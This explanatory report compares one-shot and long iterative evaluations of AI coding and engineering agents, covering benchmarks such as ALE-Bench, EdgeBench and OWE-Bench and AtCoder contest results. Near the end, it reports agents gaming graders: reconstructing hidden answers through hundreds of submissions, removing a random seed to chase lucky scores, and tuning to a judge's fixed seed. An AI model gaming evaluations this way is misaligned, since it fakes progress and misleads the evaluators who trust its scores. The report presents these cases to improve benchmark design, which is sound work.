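# Measuring AI performance over long, iterative problem-solving: refinement, consistency and the limits of one-shot tests

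## What one-shot and iterative tests measure

In a *one-shot evaluation*, an AI system submits a single answer and cannot improve it after seeing how it performs. In an *iterative evaluation*, the system may run its work, read the outcome and revise many times, often for hours, before the final grade. Even when the task and scoring rule are the same, a one-shot score measures the quality of a first answer, while an iterative score measures how far the system gets by working on the problem. The log of an iterative evaluation also records the steps the system took.

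*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, a Japanese series of programming competitions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One delivery-routing problem gives contestants a large collection of pickup and drop-off pairs on a grid. They write a program that picks a prescribed number of these pairs and plans a route from the depot and back, reaching each pickup before its drop-off. The program has two seconds of computing time per input. The score is the length of the route, and shorter is better. Computing the best possible route is infeasible, so there is no correct answer to check against, and routes can only be compared with each other.

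In a one-shot test, a model reads the problem and writes one program. The evaluator runs it on a set of inputs and records one number, the average route length. Suppose the same model instead gets ten hours, a machine to run code on and a generator of practice inputs. The table below shows what the log might look like, using invented numbers. In this example, the model is given a starting program that averages 12,000 units, and the estimated best is 8,000.

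| Elapsed time | What the agent did | Average route, practice inputs | Normalised score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Wrote a program that always drives to the nearest open stop | 11,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 hours | Added a search that swaps stops and keeps the improvements | 9,600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 hours | Rewrote the search, which now ran out of time on large inputs | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
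| 10 hours | Went back to the older search and made it faster | 9,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At the end, the evaluator runs the final program on inputs the agent never saw. The average is 9,400, a normalised score of 0.65.

This log illustrates most of the vocabulary. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It edits a file, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next edit. The *harness*, or scaffolding, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and feedback. The *budget* is the limit on the run, here ten hours, but it can also be set in steps, money or tokens (the units of text a model processes). The *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including its actions, submissions and scores over time. A *normalised score* puts the starting solution at 0 and an estimated ceiling at 1, so a route of 9,600 scores (12,000 − 9,600) / (12,000 − 8,000) = 0.60.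 The *best-so-far score* is the highest score up to a given moment. It can never fall, so the failed rewrite at hour six does not lower the figure in the last column.

The final program also has two scores: a *development score* of 0.75, on cases the agent could test against, and a *hidden score* of 0.65, on withheld cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the *deployment gap*.

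Papers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes it, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the two as separate. The distinction matters because a score reflects both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can change the score substantially. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT-4o in three harnesses on the same machine-learning competitions. The model reached medal level in 8.7% of them with the AIDE harness and 0.8% with MLAB, partly because AIDE kept prompting it to improve its score until the 24-hour limit, whereas MLAB runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes.

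### A short history of the formats

In 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The model reads a description of a function and writes the code, which passes or fails based on a handful of automatic tests. Their model Codex, now long out of date, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples per problem and any success counted. The model got no feedback between samples about which tests had failed. Chen and colleagues nevertheless described repeated sampling as an approximation of the way programmers try things and fix bugs.

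*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. Each of its 2,294 tasks pairs a real bug report or feature request with the code of a popular Python project, and the model has to produce one patch that passes tests it cannot see. The best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. By early 2026 the leading score on a vetted subset of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, had reached 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then gave two reasons for abandoning it. Of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, 59.4% had material faults in the tests or the description, and every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce some fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%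 in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Iterative benchmarks can have the same faults, and bad graders would do as much harm there and be more expensive to detect.

Later benchmarks used tasks with open-ended scores. Chan and colleagues collected 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and gave agents 24 hours for each. Agents could check whether a submission was valid but couldn't see its score, so they had to hold back some training data if they were to measure their progress. Imajuku and colleagues took 40 problems from AtCoder contests, where around a thousand people compete for either four hours or one to two weeks and keep submitting better programs. They tested models both with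 a single answer and with long refinement.

In the benchmarks of 2026, a single task can last a working day or longer. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts each of its 36 tasks from a correct but deliberately poor solution and allows between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, has 134 tasks that each sustain at least 12 hours of work. Cole and colleagues set 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours and no pass mark. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, got an average of 54.6% of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling and used 211 million tokens per task. The score is low partly because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent averaged at least two-thirds of the way.

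Giving partial credit changes scores even when the rest of the test stays the same. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) graded 30 tasks in two ways. The average was 0.221 when only full success counted and 0.653 when each stage earned partial credit. They conclude that pass/fail grading discards useful progress. But whether the progress is useful depends on the user, since someone who needs a program that handles every case gains little from one that completes four stages out of six.

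Even a long run with an open-ended score does not show improvement if the evaluator publishes only the endpoint. *EdgeBench* compares seventeen benchmarks and credits a benchmark with measuring improvement only if its makers plotted scores against time or number of attempts. Of the six earlier benchmarks it classes as long, four get no credit. The criterion is strict, since *AUTOLAB* is among the four even though Xu and colleagues analyse how their agents' runs unfold. Still, evaluators do tend to report only endpoints.

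### Four meanings of "long horizon"

Writers describe all these tasks as "long-horizon", and they mean at least four different things by it.

One way to define a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The evaluation organisation METR uses this definition in its time horizon, a measure it uses to track AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, however many tokens they consume, because a thousand people could split them.

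Task length can also be measured by how long the agent runs. In *EdgeBench*, the main runs last 12 hours, while the recorded human effort averages 57.2 hours per task. An agent can also run for a long time with hardly any work to do. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks such as watching a share price and reporting when it reaches $500. The task lasts ten minutes, or forty if the evaluator extends it, and a person would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

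Steps and tokens measure activity. Chen, Wang and Qu define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires. A run with more steps can take less time. Li and colleagues found that the model Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task and took 141 seconds over each, while MiniMax M3 needed 218 steps at 23 seconds each. At those rates, MiniMax M3 finishes in about 84 minutes, compared with 136 for Hunyuan hy4. Activity is also a poor guide to progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where a file was. It renamed its own account, sent the question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its actions changed anything outside the agent.

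Finally, tests differ in the number of feedback cycles, meaning how often the agent learns how a version of its work performs while it can still act on the result. In one *EdgeBench* run, an agent submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours and got scores back. In the aircraft-design task of Cole and colleagues, the agent has up to eight hours but cannot run the simulator that grades it. It relies on some bench measurements, a few practice flights and any physics models it writes itself. Both runs can last many hours, but they offer very different opportunities to learn from results.

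Published averages often mix these units. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the average run took 239 turns of the agent's loop, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes. The last figure mostly reflects the evaluators' 90-minute time limit.

### What a single score hides

Iterative tests can measure *improvement within a run*, which is how a solution changes from the first working version to the last. They can also measure *consistency*, which is whether the same agent does equally well when it repeats a task and when it works on different tasks. A single one-shot test can measure neither. Repeated one-shot tests can measure the consistency of first answers, but not of the work that follows them.

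A final score does not show how much an agent improved along the way. In the *EdgeBench* run with 224 submissions, the task was to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal from detector data. The best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100, and only 27 of the submissions raised it by at least a tenth of a point. An agent that started at 66 and barely improved would have finished with almost the same score. Models with similar first scores can also improve by very different amounts. On 18 tasks where models released between September 2025 and April 2026 started out about level, the newest frontier model gained roughly eight times as much over the next two hours as the oldest. A one-shot test on those tasks would have shown almost no progress from the oldest model to the newest. ByteDance's researchers picked the tasks because the starting scores were similar, so the result does not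 mean that first attempts are generally uninformative.

Xu and colleagues similarly report that an agent's persistence in measuring and editing predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. This is a correlation, and causation may run both ways, since an agent whose edits keep improving its results has more reason to continue.

Their results also show that an average can hide differences in consistency between runs. Over three runs per task, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 had nearly equal averages, at 0.36 and 0.35, but taking the best of the three runs gives 0.53 and 0.44. GPT-5.4's scores varied more from run to run, with higher peaks and lower troughs. It is the better choice for a user who can run an agent three times and keep the best result, though there is no strong reason to prefer it for a single run.

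An average also hides differences between problems. A success rate of 50% could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. More attempts would help only with the tasks where its results varied.

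### What one-shot tests do well

One-shot tests are still useful, first because they cost less to run. In the one-shot comparison by Imajuku and colleagues, models cost between less than one cent and 73 cents per problem. An attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 in *OWE-Bench* costs $105.08 on average, so eight attempts at each of 26 tasks cost about $21,900 for one model. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the iterative format itself adds to the cost. Lower costs also allow more attempts per problem, which makes the results more statistically precise. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for every HumanEval problem, while the 2026 benchmarks mostly use between one and eight runs per task.

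One-shot tests are also easier to repeat. Two laboratories that send the same prompt to the same model and run the same tests need to hold little else constant. An iterative result depends on the harness, the hardware and how fast the provider serves the model. Li and colleagues found that agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond, so under a time limit a faster server could raise a score with no change to the model. Iterative tests have more parts that can fail, too. METR's evaluations involve around a thousand agent runs, which in theory take a day, but infrastructure failures and tasks that need fixing mean the process takes at least one to two weeks.

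One-shot tests make models easier to compare because a pass rate on a fixed set of problems requires no decision about how long to let them work. On iterative tests, that decision can change the ranking. Hunyuan hy4 came fourth in the ranking by Li and colleagues, which used a three-hour limit, but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit.

Sometimes the model's first answer is the one that gets used. Chen and colleagues pointed out that when a programmer uses a model as autocomplete, only one suggestion appears on the screen and there are no tests to filter it. The ability to improve an answer over ten hours of revision would not help in that setting.

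## The same models tested once and over four hours

ALE-Bench, the source of the delivery-routing problem, tested several models both once and over four hours, on the same problems with the same graders. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the benchmark with AtCoder, which runs the contests, and released it in June 2025. Imajuku and colleagues tested models from spring 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still a useful example of how to compare the two formats and what can go wrong.

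### The contests and the session

AtCoder holds 10 to 18 contests a year in heuristics, which are methods that find good answers but aren't guaranteed to find the best one. Each contest has one new problem, on a subject such as routing, production planning or puzzle-solving. Of the 40 problems in ALE-Bench, 23 come from short contests of about four hours and 17 from long contests of 199 to 367 hours. A standard technique works well in some short contests. The most common is simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Long contests depend more on repeated testing to find a method that suits the particular problem.

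Each attempt at a problem is a timed session. The agent can read the problem statement and do test runs, which execute its program in an isolated copy of AtCoder's environment and return any errors, the running time, the memory used and the score. It can also use a visualiser that draws what the program did, such as a route on a map. It can submit a final program only once, and doing so ends the session.

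The test runs include a *public evaluation* on 50 fixed inputs, which gives a development score, and the agent can also generate as many practice inputs as it likes. Submission triggers a *private evaluation*, which gives the hidden score. It uses the inputs that decided the original contest, typically hundreds for a short contest and thousands for a long one.

The benchmark then converts the hidden score into a number that can be compared and averaged across different problems, such as planning a delivery route and scheduling a factory. It finds the rank the score would have earned in the original contest and converts that rank into a number called *performance*, using AtCoder's own method, which resembles chess's Elo ratings. Performance usually falls between 0 and 3,500, and human contestants average 1,260. But because performance depends on rank, a slightly shorter route can raise it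 a lot where many contestants had similar scores and hardly at all where their scores were spread out.

A program that fails on even one private input gets zero for the whole problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that used 1.98 of the 2 seconds allowed. These passed the public evaluation, then ran over the limit on a few private inputs because running times fluctuate slightly. Gemini's performance on two problems was 123 and −70, while o4-mini-high (OpenAI's o4-mini on its high reasoning setting) got more than 2,200 on both. Without those two problems, Gemini's average after four hours of refinement would have been about 1,420 instead of 1,352.

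### One answer against four hours

In the one-shot test, 22 models each read the problem and wrote a program. Four of them also took the refinement test, which lasted four hours per problem. After each program, the harness ran the public evaluation, returned the score on every input, and prompted the model to interpret the feedback and write a better version. A full record of these exchanges would have been too long for the models to read, so each model kept a written summary of its attempts. At every step, the model was given the problem, its summary, its best program so far and its latest one. When time ran out, the harness submitted the program with the highest public score.

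| Model | One-shot performance | After four hours | Gain | Cost per problem, one-shot | Cost per problem, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | 679 | $0.04 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | 520 | $0.47 | $11.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 1,220 | 460 | $0.06 | $1.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | 448 | $0.01 | $2.14 |

All four models gained more than 400 points. o4-mini-high averaged 1,520, which placed it in the top 22.3% of regular human contestants, and GPT-4.1 mini placed near the middle. All four refined models reached 2,000 on at least one problem, which none of the 22 models did when limited to one answer. On the delivery problem, three of the four finished between 2,440 and 2,472, and GPT-4.1 mini finished at 1,322.

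o3-high scored highest in the one-shot test, with 1,044. Imajuku and colleagues did not include it in the refinement test, so we don't know whether it would also have finished first after four hours. Their results do show that refinement can make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1 mini was 275 points behind o3-high with one answer, but after four hours it finished 173 points above o3-high's one-shot score, at about three times the cost.

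In the table, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 9 points apart with one answer in C++ and 168 apart after four hours. Since each figure comes from a single run, the near-tie in C++ may have been luck, and o4-mini-high may have been the better model on these problems from the start. With one answer, it led by 159 points in Python and 126 in Rust.

Progress within a run also varied a lot between problems. On the contest AHC041, o4-mini-high's public score rose steadily, with large gains well into the run, and its program grew longer as the model added features. On AHC045, its public score hardly improved over the four hours.

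### Three harnesses, one model

A further experiment kept the model fixed and changed the harness. It used a subset of 10 problems, five short and five long, which an AtCoder organiser had picked to be varied and relatively hard. Scores on the subset run lower than on the full set (o4-mini-high gets 1,411 instead of 1,520 with the same refinement loop), so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, again with four hours per problem:

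| Harness | Average performance | Short contests | Long contests | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 903 | 726 | 1,080 | $3.25 |
| Simple refinement loop | 1,198 | 1,160 | 1,237 | $11.10 |
| ALE-Agent, basic version | 1,167 | 1,121 | 1,213 | $7.64 |
| ALE-Agent with domain knowledge | 1,264 | 1,448 | 1,079 | $11.12 |
| ALE-Agent with domain knowledge and wide search | 1,879 | 2,285 | 1,474 | $100.33 |

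ALE-Agent is a harness that Sakana AI designed for these contests. The basic version improves one program at a time, much like the simple loop, and does about as well. The second version adds prompts based on expert knowledge, including one to reconsider which changes the simulated annealing search can make and another to look for the slowest part of the code. It also gives the model three tries at each planned improvement, where the basic version accepts the first program that runs correctly. The second version scored 97 points higher, although its score on long contests fell. The gain could come from the prompts, the extra tries or chance, because each version ran only once on ten problems.

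Wide search made a much bigger difference. The harness keeps a tree of programs, picks the most promising one and asks the model for 30 different successors in parallel. It tests them all, then repeats this with the most promising program it hasn't yet expanded. Over four hours this produced about 1,000 programs per problem. Performance rose on all ten problems, by between 121 and 1,416 points, which noise alone would be very unlikely to produce. On AHC039 the final program scored 2,880, equivalent to fifth place in the original contest. Imajuku and colleagues submitted it to AtCoder's own system, which confirmed the placing.

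The wide search also cost $100 per problem, nine times as much as the $11 version before it. The results were much better, but no one tested the simple loop at $100 per problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree and how much from the extra spending.

OpenHands, a general-purpose harness for software work, did badly here mainly because the agents often stopped long before the four hours were up. Across all 40 problems, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 625 in OpenHands, below the 769 it got from one answer, and it spent 11 cents per problem compared with $2.14 in the simple loop. The instructions may have contributed. The first prompt instructed the agent to keep refining even after its program worked, but the prompt that came with later feedback instructed it to finish if it thought it had done its best. In the simple loop, the model could not choose to stop, because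 the harness prompted it for another version until the time ran out.

### What the comparison can support

The one-shot condition allowed each model up to five programs per problem. If a program failed to compile, broke the output format or ran too slowly on the public inputs, the model saw the error and could try again, but it had to stop at the first program that ran correctly on all 50 inputs. Imajuku and colleagues did this so that a trivial formatting mistake would not hide a good algorithm. Judging by the costs, o4-mini-high needed about 1.1 responses per problem and Gemini 2.5 Pro about two. The condition therefore measures the quality of the first working program. That arguably makes it a better baseline for studying refinement than a strict single answer, because much less of the later gain can come from repairing programs that crashed. A strict single answer would have scored lower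 and made refinement look more effective.

The refinement condition gave the models scores as feedback, four hours to work and many more attempts. Dividing cost per problem by cost per response gives roughly 50 responses per problem for DeepSeek-R1, 80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 150 for o4-mini-high and 200 for GPT-4.1 mini. The best of 150 programs would normally beat the first even if the model learned nothing between attempts. The researchers did not run a third condition with as many independent programs and no feedback, which they would have needed to separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated sampling.

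Some evidence suggests that information from earlier attempts mattered. On some problems DeepSeek-R1 kept failing to write the summary the harness required, so it started each new version without its notes, and it made little progress in the four hours. The gradual growth of the programs on AHC041 also looks more like building on earlier work than a series of fresh starts. Neither observation is enough to work out how many of the 400 to 700 points came from learning.

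The time limit makes the results on long contests hard to interpret. All four refined models did better on short contests than on long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that in four hours a model can outdo people by trying far more programs than they can, while a long contest gives people time to devise more sophisticated solutions. That is plausible, but the models also had only four hours on the long problems, between 1% and 2% of the time the human contestants had. (People sleep and go to work during a two-week contest, so the difference in working time is smaller, though still large.) ALE-Bench's rules would have allowed the models the full length of each contest. The experiment shows that these models could not match in four hours what experts did in one or two weeks, but it provides little evidence of how they would have done with the full time.

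The comparison with people is also unequal in other ways. Human contestants had a live leaderboard, and some could guess from other people's scores which approaches were working. The models had no leaderboard, but they could use algorithms and software libraries that did not exist when the oldest contests took place in 2021.

Each configuration ran only once. The improvement from refinement is large and appears in all four models, so repeated runs would be unlikely to overturn it. The models' ranking is less certain. Imajuku and colleagues argue that a long series of trials reduces the effect of luck in individual steps, but acknowledge that only multiple runs could establish this.

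The researchers checked in two ways whether the models had simply remembered solutions. First, they plotted each model's performance on every problem against the contest date. If a model had memorised solutions, its scores should drop for contests held after its training data ends. They saw no notable change around that date for any model. This is a fairly weak test, because the newest problem dates from April 2025 and a recently trained model would have had few later contests to compare. Second, an AtCoder organiser who knew the leading human solutions read all 12 programs that scored at least 2,000 after simple refinement, and found none close enough to suggest copying. It is therefore unlikely that the best programs were copied directly, although a model could still have picked up the winning idea from a discussion of the contest and written its own code.

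These checks do not apply to newer models. Sakana AI published the problems in June 2025, so they could be in the training data of every leading model of late 2026.

### Newer models and live contests

Sakana AI has continued to test models on the benchmark, and the current version of its *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) dates from March 2026. In the setting labeled "self-refine x1", the evaluators draw 15 responses from a model and keep the one with the median score on 50 local inputs, so that a lucky or unlucky first attempt has less effect on the result.

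A pass/fail version of the test would now be of little use. Stanford's AIMS Lab took results from Imajuku and colleagues' benchmark for 102 models at five refinement budgets and recorded only whether each program was accepted. By that measure, two versions of GPT-5.1 score 100% and GPT-5.2 scores 99.5%. Almost every program by these models runs correctly, so only the open-ended score can show which programs are good.

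Live contests give better evidence about the gap between AI systems and experts, because the problem is new to everyone. ALE-Agent first entered one while still in development, with wide search but without the domain knowledge, and came 154th in AHC046 with a performance of 1,915. In a later replay of the same contest on ALE-Bench, the full version scored 2,153. On 18 May 2025 it came 21st out of more than 1,000 people in AHC047, another four-hour contest. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* attributes this result partly to the number of candidates the agent can try, since it generates hundreds or thousands in four hours while a person might revise a program a dozen times. Sakana AI also found that the agent sometimes worked on parts of a program that barely affected the score, and that it struggled with two-week contests and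 with problems that did not suit simulated annealing.

Two months later, OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where about a dozen of the world's best contestants compete. The model worked for ten hours without human help and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes how Dębiak overtook it late in the contest. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) reports that his final score was about 9.5% higher than the model's.

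ALE-Agent won its first contest on 14 December 2025, finishing ahead of 804 human participants in the four-hour AHC058. The problem was to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on up several levels. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about $1,300 in total. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to find it difficult because a good solution seemed to require insight from experiments. The agent's logs contained no such insight, and Nochide thought people had still done better on the part of the problem that called for it. The agent won with a form of simulated annealing that could rebuild large parts of the plan in one step, which Nochide had not anticipated.

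It won one contest, but its results across all the contests it had entered gave it a rating of 2,592, which would have ranked 66th among active users. AtCoder's rating formula rewards high scores more than it penalises low ones. One human finalist, eijirou, has a rating of 3,281 in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026). In December 2025 the company still described matching top experts on tasks lasting several days as a future goal.

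OpenAI's system reached that level in July 2026, at the next World Tour Finals. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the heuristic contest now ran over two days, with no submissions overnight, and a final evaluation on unseen inputs decided the ranking. The organisers chose a problem that they thought would favour people, but the system won easily, and Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes his guess that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The system also won the companion contest on exact algorithms. In a livestream of that contest, OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness and no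 internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports Minaiev's view that OpenAI could not have solved most of those algorithm problems six months earlier.

The best AI systems have overtaken the best people in heuristic contests of up to two days. About a year earlier, the strongest version of ALE-Agent ranked in the top 6.8% on average across ten old problems. The live results don't include any contests of one or two weeks, the format in which the 2025 models were furthest behind. If Dębiak's guess is right, experts with two weeks could match the system's two-day result. Whether they could win would depend on how much the system improved in the remaining twelve days.

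## Choosing tasks and designing the feedback

An iterative test needs tasks on which an agent can keep improving for hours. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* required tasks to have a best possible score beyond any current agent's reach and to reward repeated revision rather than a single good attempt. It excluded tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as operating a program through its graphical interface, because a low score there could reflect poor image recognition rather than a failure to learn.

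The tasks should also have no pass mark. A pass mark gives the agent a reason to stop, and it no longer separates models once they all reach it, as on ALE-Bench. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 working programs, most of them scientific applications from supercomputing competitions, and eight hours per program to make it run faster without changing what it computed. Each agent produced correct programs for between 26 and 32 of the tasks, so a test of correctness alone would have given them similar scores. The average share of running time they saved, counting failures as zero, ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks and saved 37.9%, while Kimi K3 failed on four and still saved 42.5%.

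Improving on a task should require more than finding an existing tool. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues asked each expert who proposed a task to name the relevant public work and explain what engineering would remain after adapting it. Where public tools existed, the experts ran the closest ones from start to finish, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's model of how air pollution spreads. None of these tools scored above 0.259 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

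An agent also has to be able to test its work many times. The competition programs that Liu and colleagues adapted normally run for hours on clusters of computers, so the team reduced the inputs and the number of iterations until each program fitted on one machine. A gain on the small version may not carry over to the full one, however. They also timed the whole program rather than its slowest part, so an agent that doubles the speed of a step taking a tenth of the running time cuts the total running time by only 5%.

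### Floor, baseline and ceiling

Seconds, building costs and millimetres of error have no meaningful average. Cole and colleagues therefore convert the result of each task into a reward, and fix three points on the reward scale. The *floor* is the reward for missing, invalid or rule-breaking work. The *baseline*, b, is the reward for the starting solution. The *ceiling*, c, is an estimate of the best performance that current technology allows. A solution with reward r then gets a normalised score of

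max(0, min(1, (r − b) / (c − b))).

With b = 0.2, c = 0.9 and r = 0.55, the score is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5, so the agent has covered half the distance from the starting solution to the ceiling. The outer parts of the formula keep the score between 0 and 1, so a solution worse than the starting one gets 0 and one that beats the ceiling gets 1.

The baseline should be at least as high as the reward an agent can get without doing the work. In one OWE-Bench task, the agent must write a program that turns drawings of machine parts into editable 3D models. An agent that just returns a public example gets a reward of 0.098, so the baseline is set to that value and copying earns a normalised score of zero.

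The ceiling is harder to set, because usually nobody knows the best possible result. If the true ceiling in the example above were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the same work would score 0.875. On a single task, a wrong ceiling does not change the order of the agents, although one that is too low can make several of them tie at 1. It can change the order in an average over several tasks, because a lower ceiling makes the differences between agents on that task larger, which gives the task more weight. The table below shows this with invented numbers. Both tasks have a baseline of 0.2, and the ceiling of task 2 is 0.9 throughout.

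| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on task 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Reward on task 2 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Average normalised score if task 1's ceiling is 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average normalised score if task 1's ceiling is 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Agent B leads with the first ceiling and agent A with the second, though neither agent's work has changed.

Cole and colleagues use five kinds of ceiling across their 26 tasks:

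| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model or reference solution of what is attainable | 8 | A storm-surge forecast that uses the true hydrodynamics |
| Exact answer | 6 | Every chess puzzle solved |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | The speed that a graphics chip's hardware would allow for a given calculation |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | A concrete building frame 0.37% cheaper than the best known design |
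| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | A 100-point cap for an aircraft, based on hand-tuned reference designs |

The ceilings used to normalise scores can be wrong in different ways. A ceiling set at the exact answer is never too low, but it may be out of reach, as it may be for one task whose ceiling is a perfect forecast of 600 chemical concentrations. An agent can get close to a ceiling set at the best known result, but it may also go well past it. Ceilings estimated from a model can be imprecise. For a task on speeding up a graphics library, the ceiling is 6.64 times fewer processor instructions, but the cost model behind that figure allows anything from 3.7 to 8.3 times. Cole and colleagues accept that normalised scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly and are not percentages of human ability.

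The reward scale is also logarithmic for most of the engineering bounds. Closing 95% of the gap to the bound gives a reward of 1, and each halving of the remaining gap adds 0.23. The second halving closes only half as much of the original gap as the first, but it is often at least as hard.

Some benchmarks avoid estimating a ceiling by using a score that already has one. Liu and colleagues score the share of running time saved, which cannot exceed 1. A program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.9. Going from ten to twenty times as fast adds only 0.05, so large speedups look alike. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 67.4% to 59.4% in time saved, but Opus is slightly ahead on the geometric mean of the speedups, at 3.94 to 3.83.

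*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets 25 tasks on the software that trains and runs AI models, and scores them using measures with no upper limit, such as calculations per second. In one task, the agent has to compress the working memory that a video-generating model keeps while it runs. The method designed by people compresses it by a factor of 6.82 on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached a factor of 19.86. Capping scores at the human result would have given Opus the same score as an agent that only matched that result. *Infrathon* combines the tasks by ranking the models on each one, but ranks ignore the size of the lead. Qwen 3.8 Flash won one task by processing 154.33 steps per minute against 151.17 for Opus, and this lead of about 2% counts as much as a larger one.

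### What the agent sees while it works

*EdgeBench* gives the agent feedback through two loops. In the fast inner loop, the agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the task's files and some local tests, which it can run without limit. In the slower outer loop, the agent submits its work to a server, which copies it into a separate judge container, evaluates it on cases the agent cannot see and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The server limits the number of submissions and enforces a wait between them, which was two minutes in the gravitational-wave run described earlier. If grading takes a long time, the agent can keep working. The form of the feedback depends on the task. A game returns a score for each episode, while a financial or legal document receives criticism based on a marking scheme.

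ByteDance's researchers also score the agent's files at fixed intervals, every 30 minutes in the gravitational-wave run, and never show it the results. With submissions alone, they would have no measurements for an agent that worked for three hours without submitting. The extra scores fill these gaps without helping the agent, provided nothing leaks to it. Li and colleagues, who also run their grader every 30 minutes, clear the grader's logs before the agent resumes and keep the grader separate from the agent's running processes.

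Every score the agent sees reveals something about the hidden cases. Suppose the judge reports the error on each case. If a guess of 5 is off by 3, the answer must be 2 or 8, and one more guess shows which. *EdgeBench* reports that, during development, an agent did this on a task about predicting fluid flow past a cylinder. After more than 400 submissions, it had reconstructed the hidden answers, and its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

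Agents can also take advantage of randomness in the judge. One agent wrote a program to play the dungeon game NetHack, then removed the fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501. In a task with a simulated walking robot, the judge always used the same random seed, and one agent's controller scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 local trials. ByteDance's researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks. They combined the feedback over many cases, limited submissions and tested random tasks on several hidden seeds.

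Cole and colleagues removed the outer loop. Their agents get practice cases and can write their own tests, but can never query the hidden grader. An agent may submit many versions, and the last one counts. After the run, an isolated program with no network access grades the work on the hidden cases. For most tasks, it also grades the work on the practice cases with the same formula, and comparing the two scores gives the deployment gap. The evaluator can still study progress within a run by grading the earlier submissions on the hidden cases afterward, as Cole and colleagues did.

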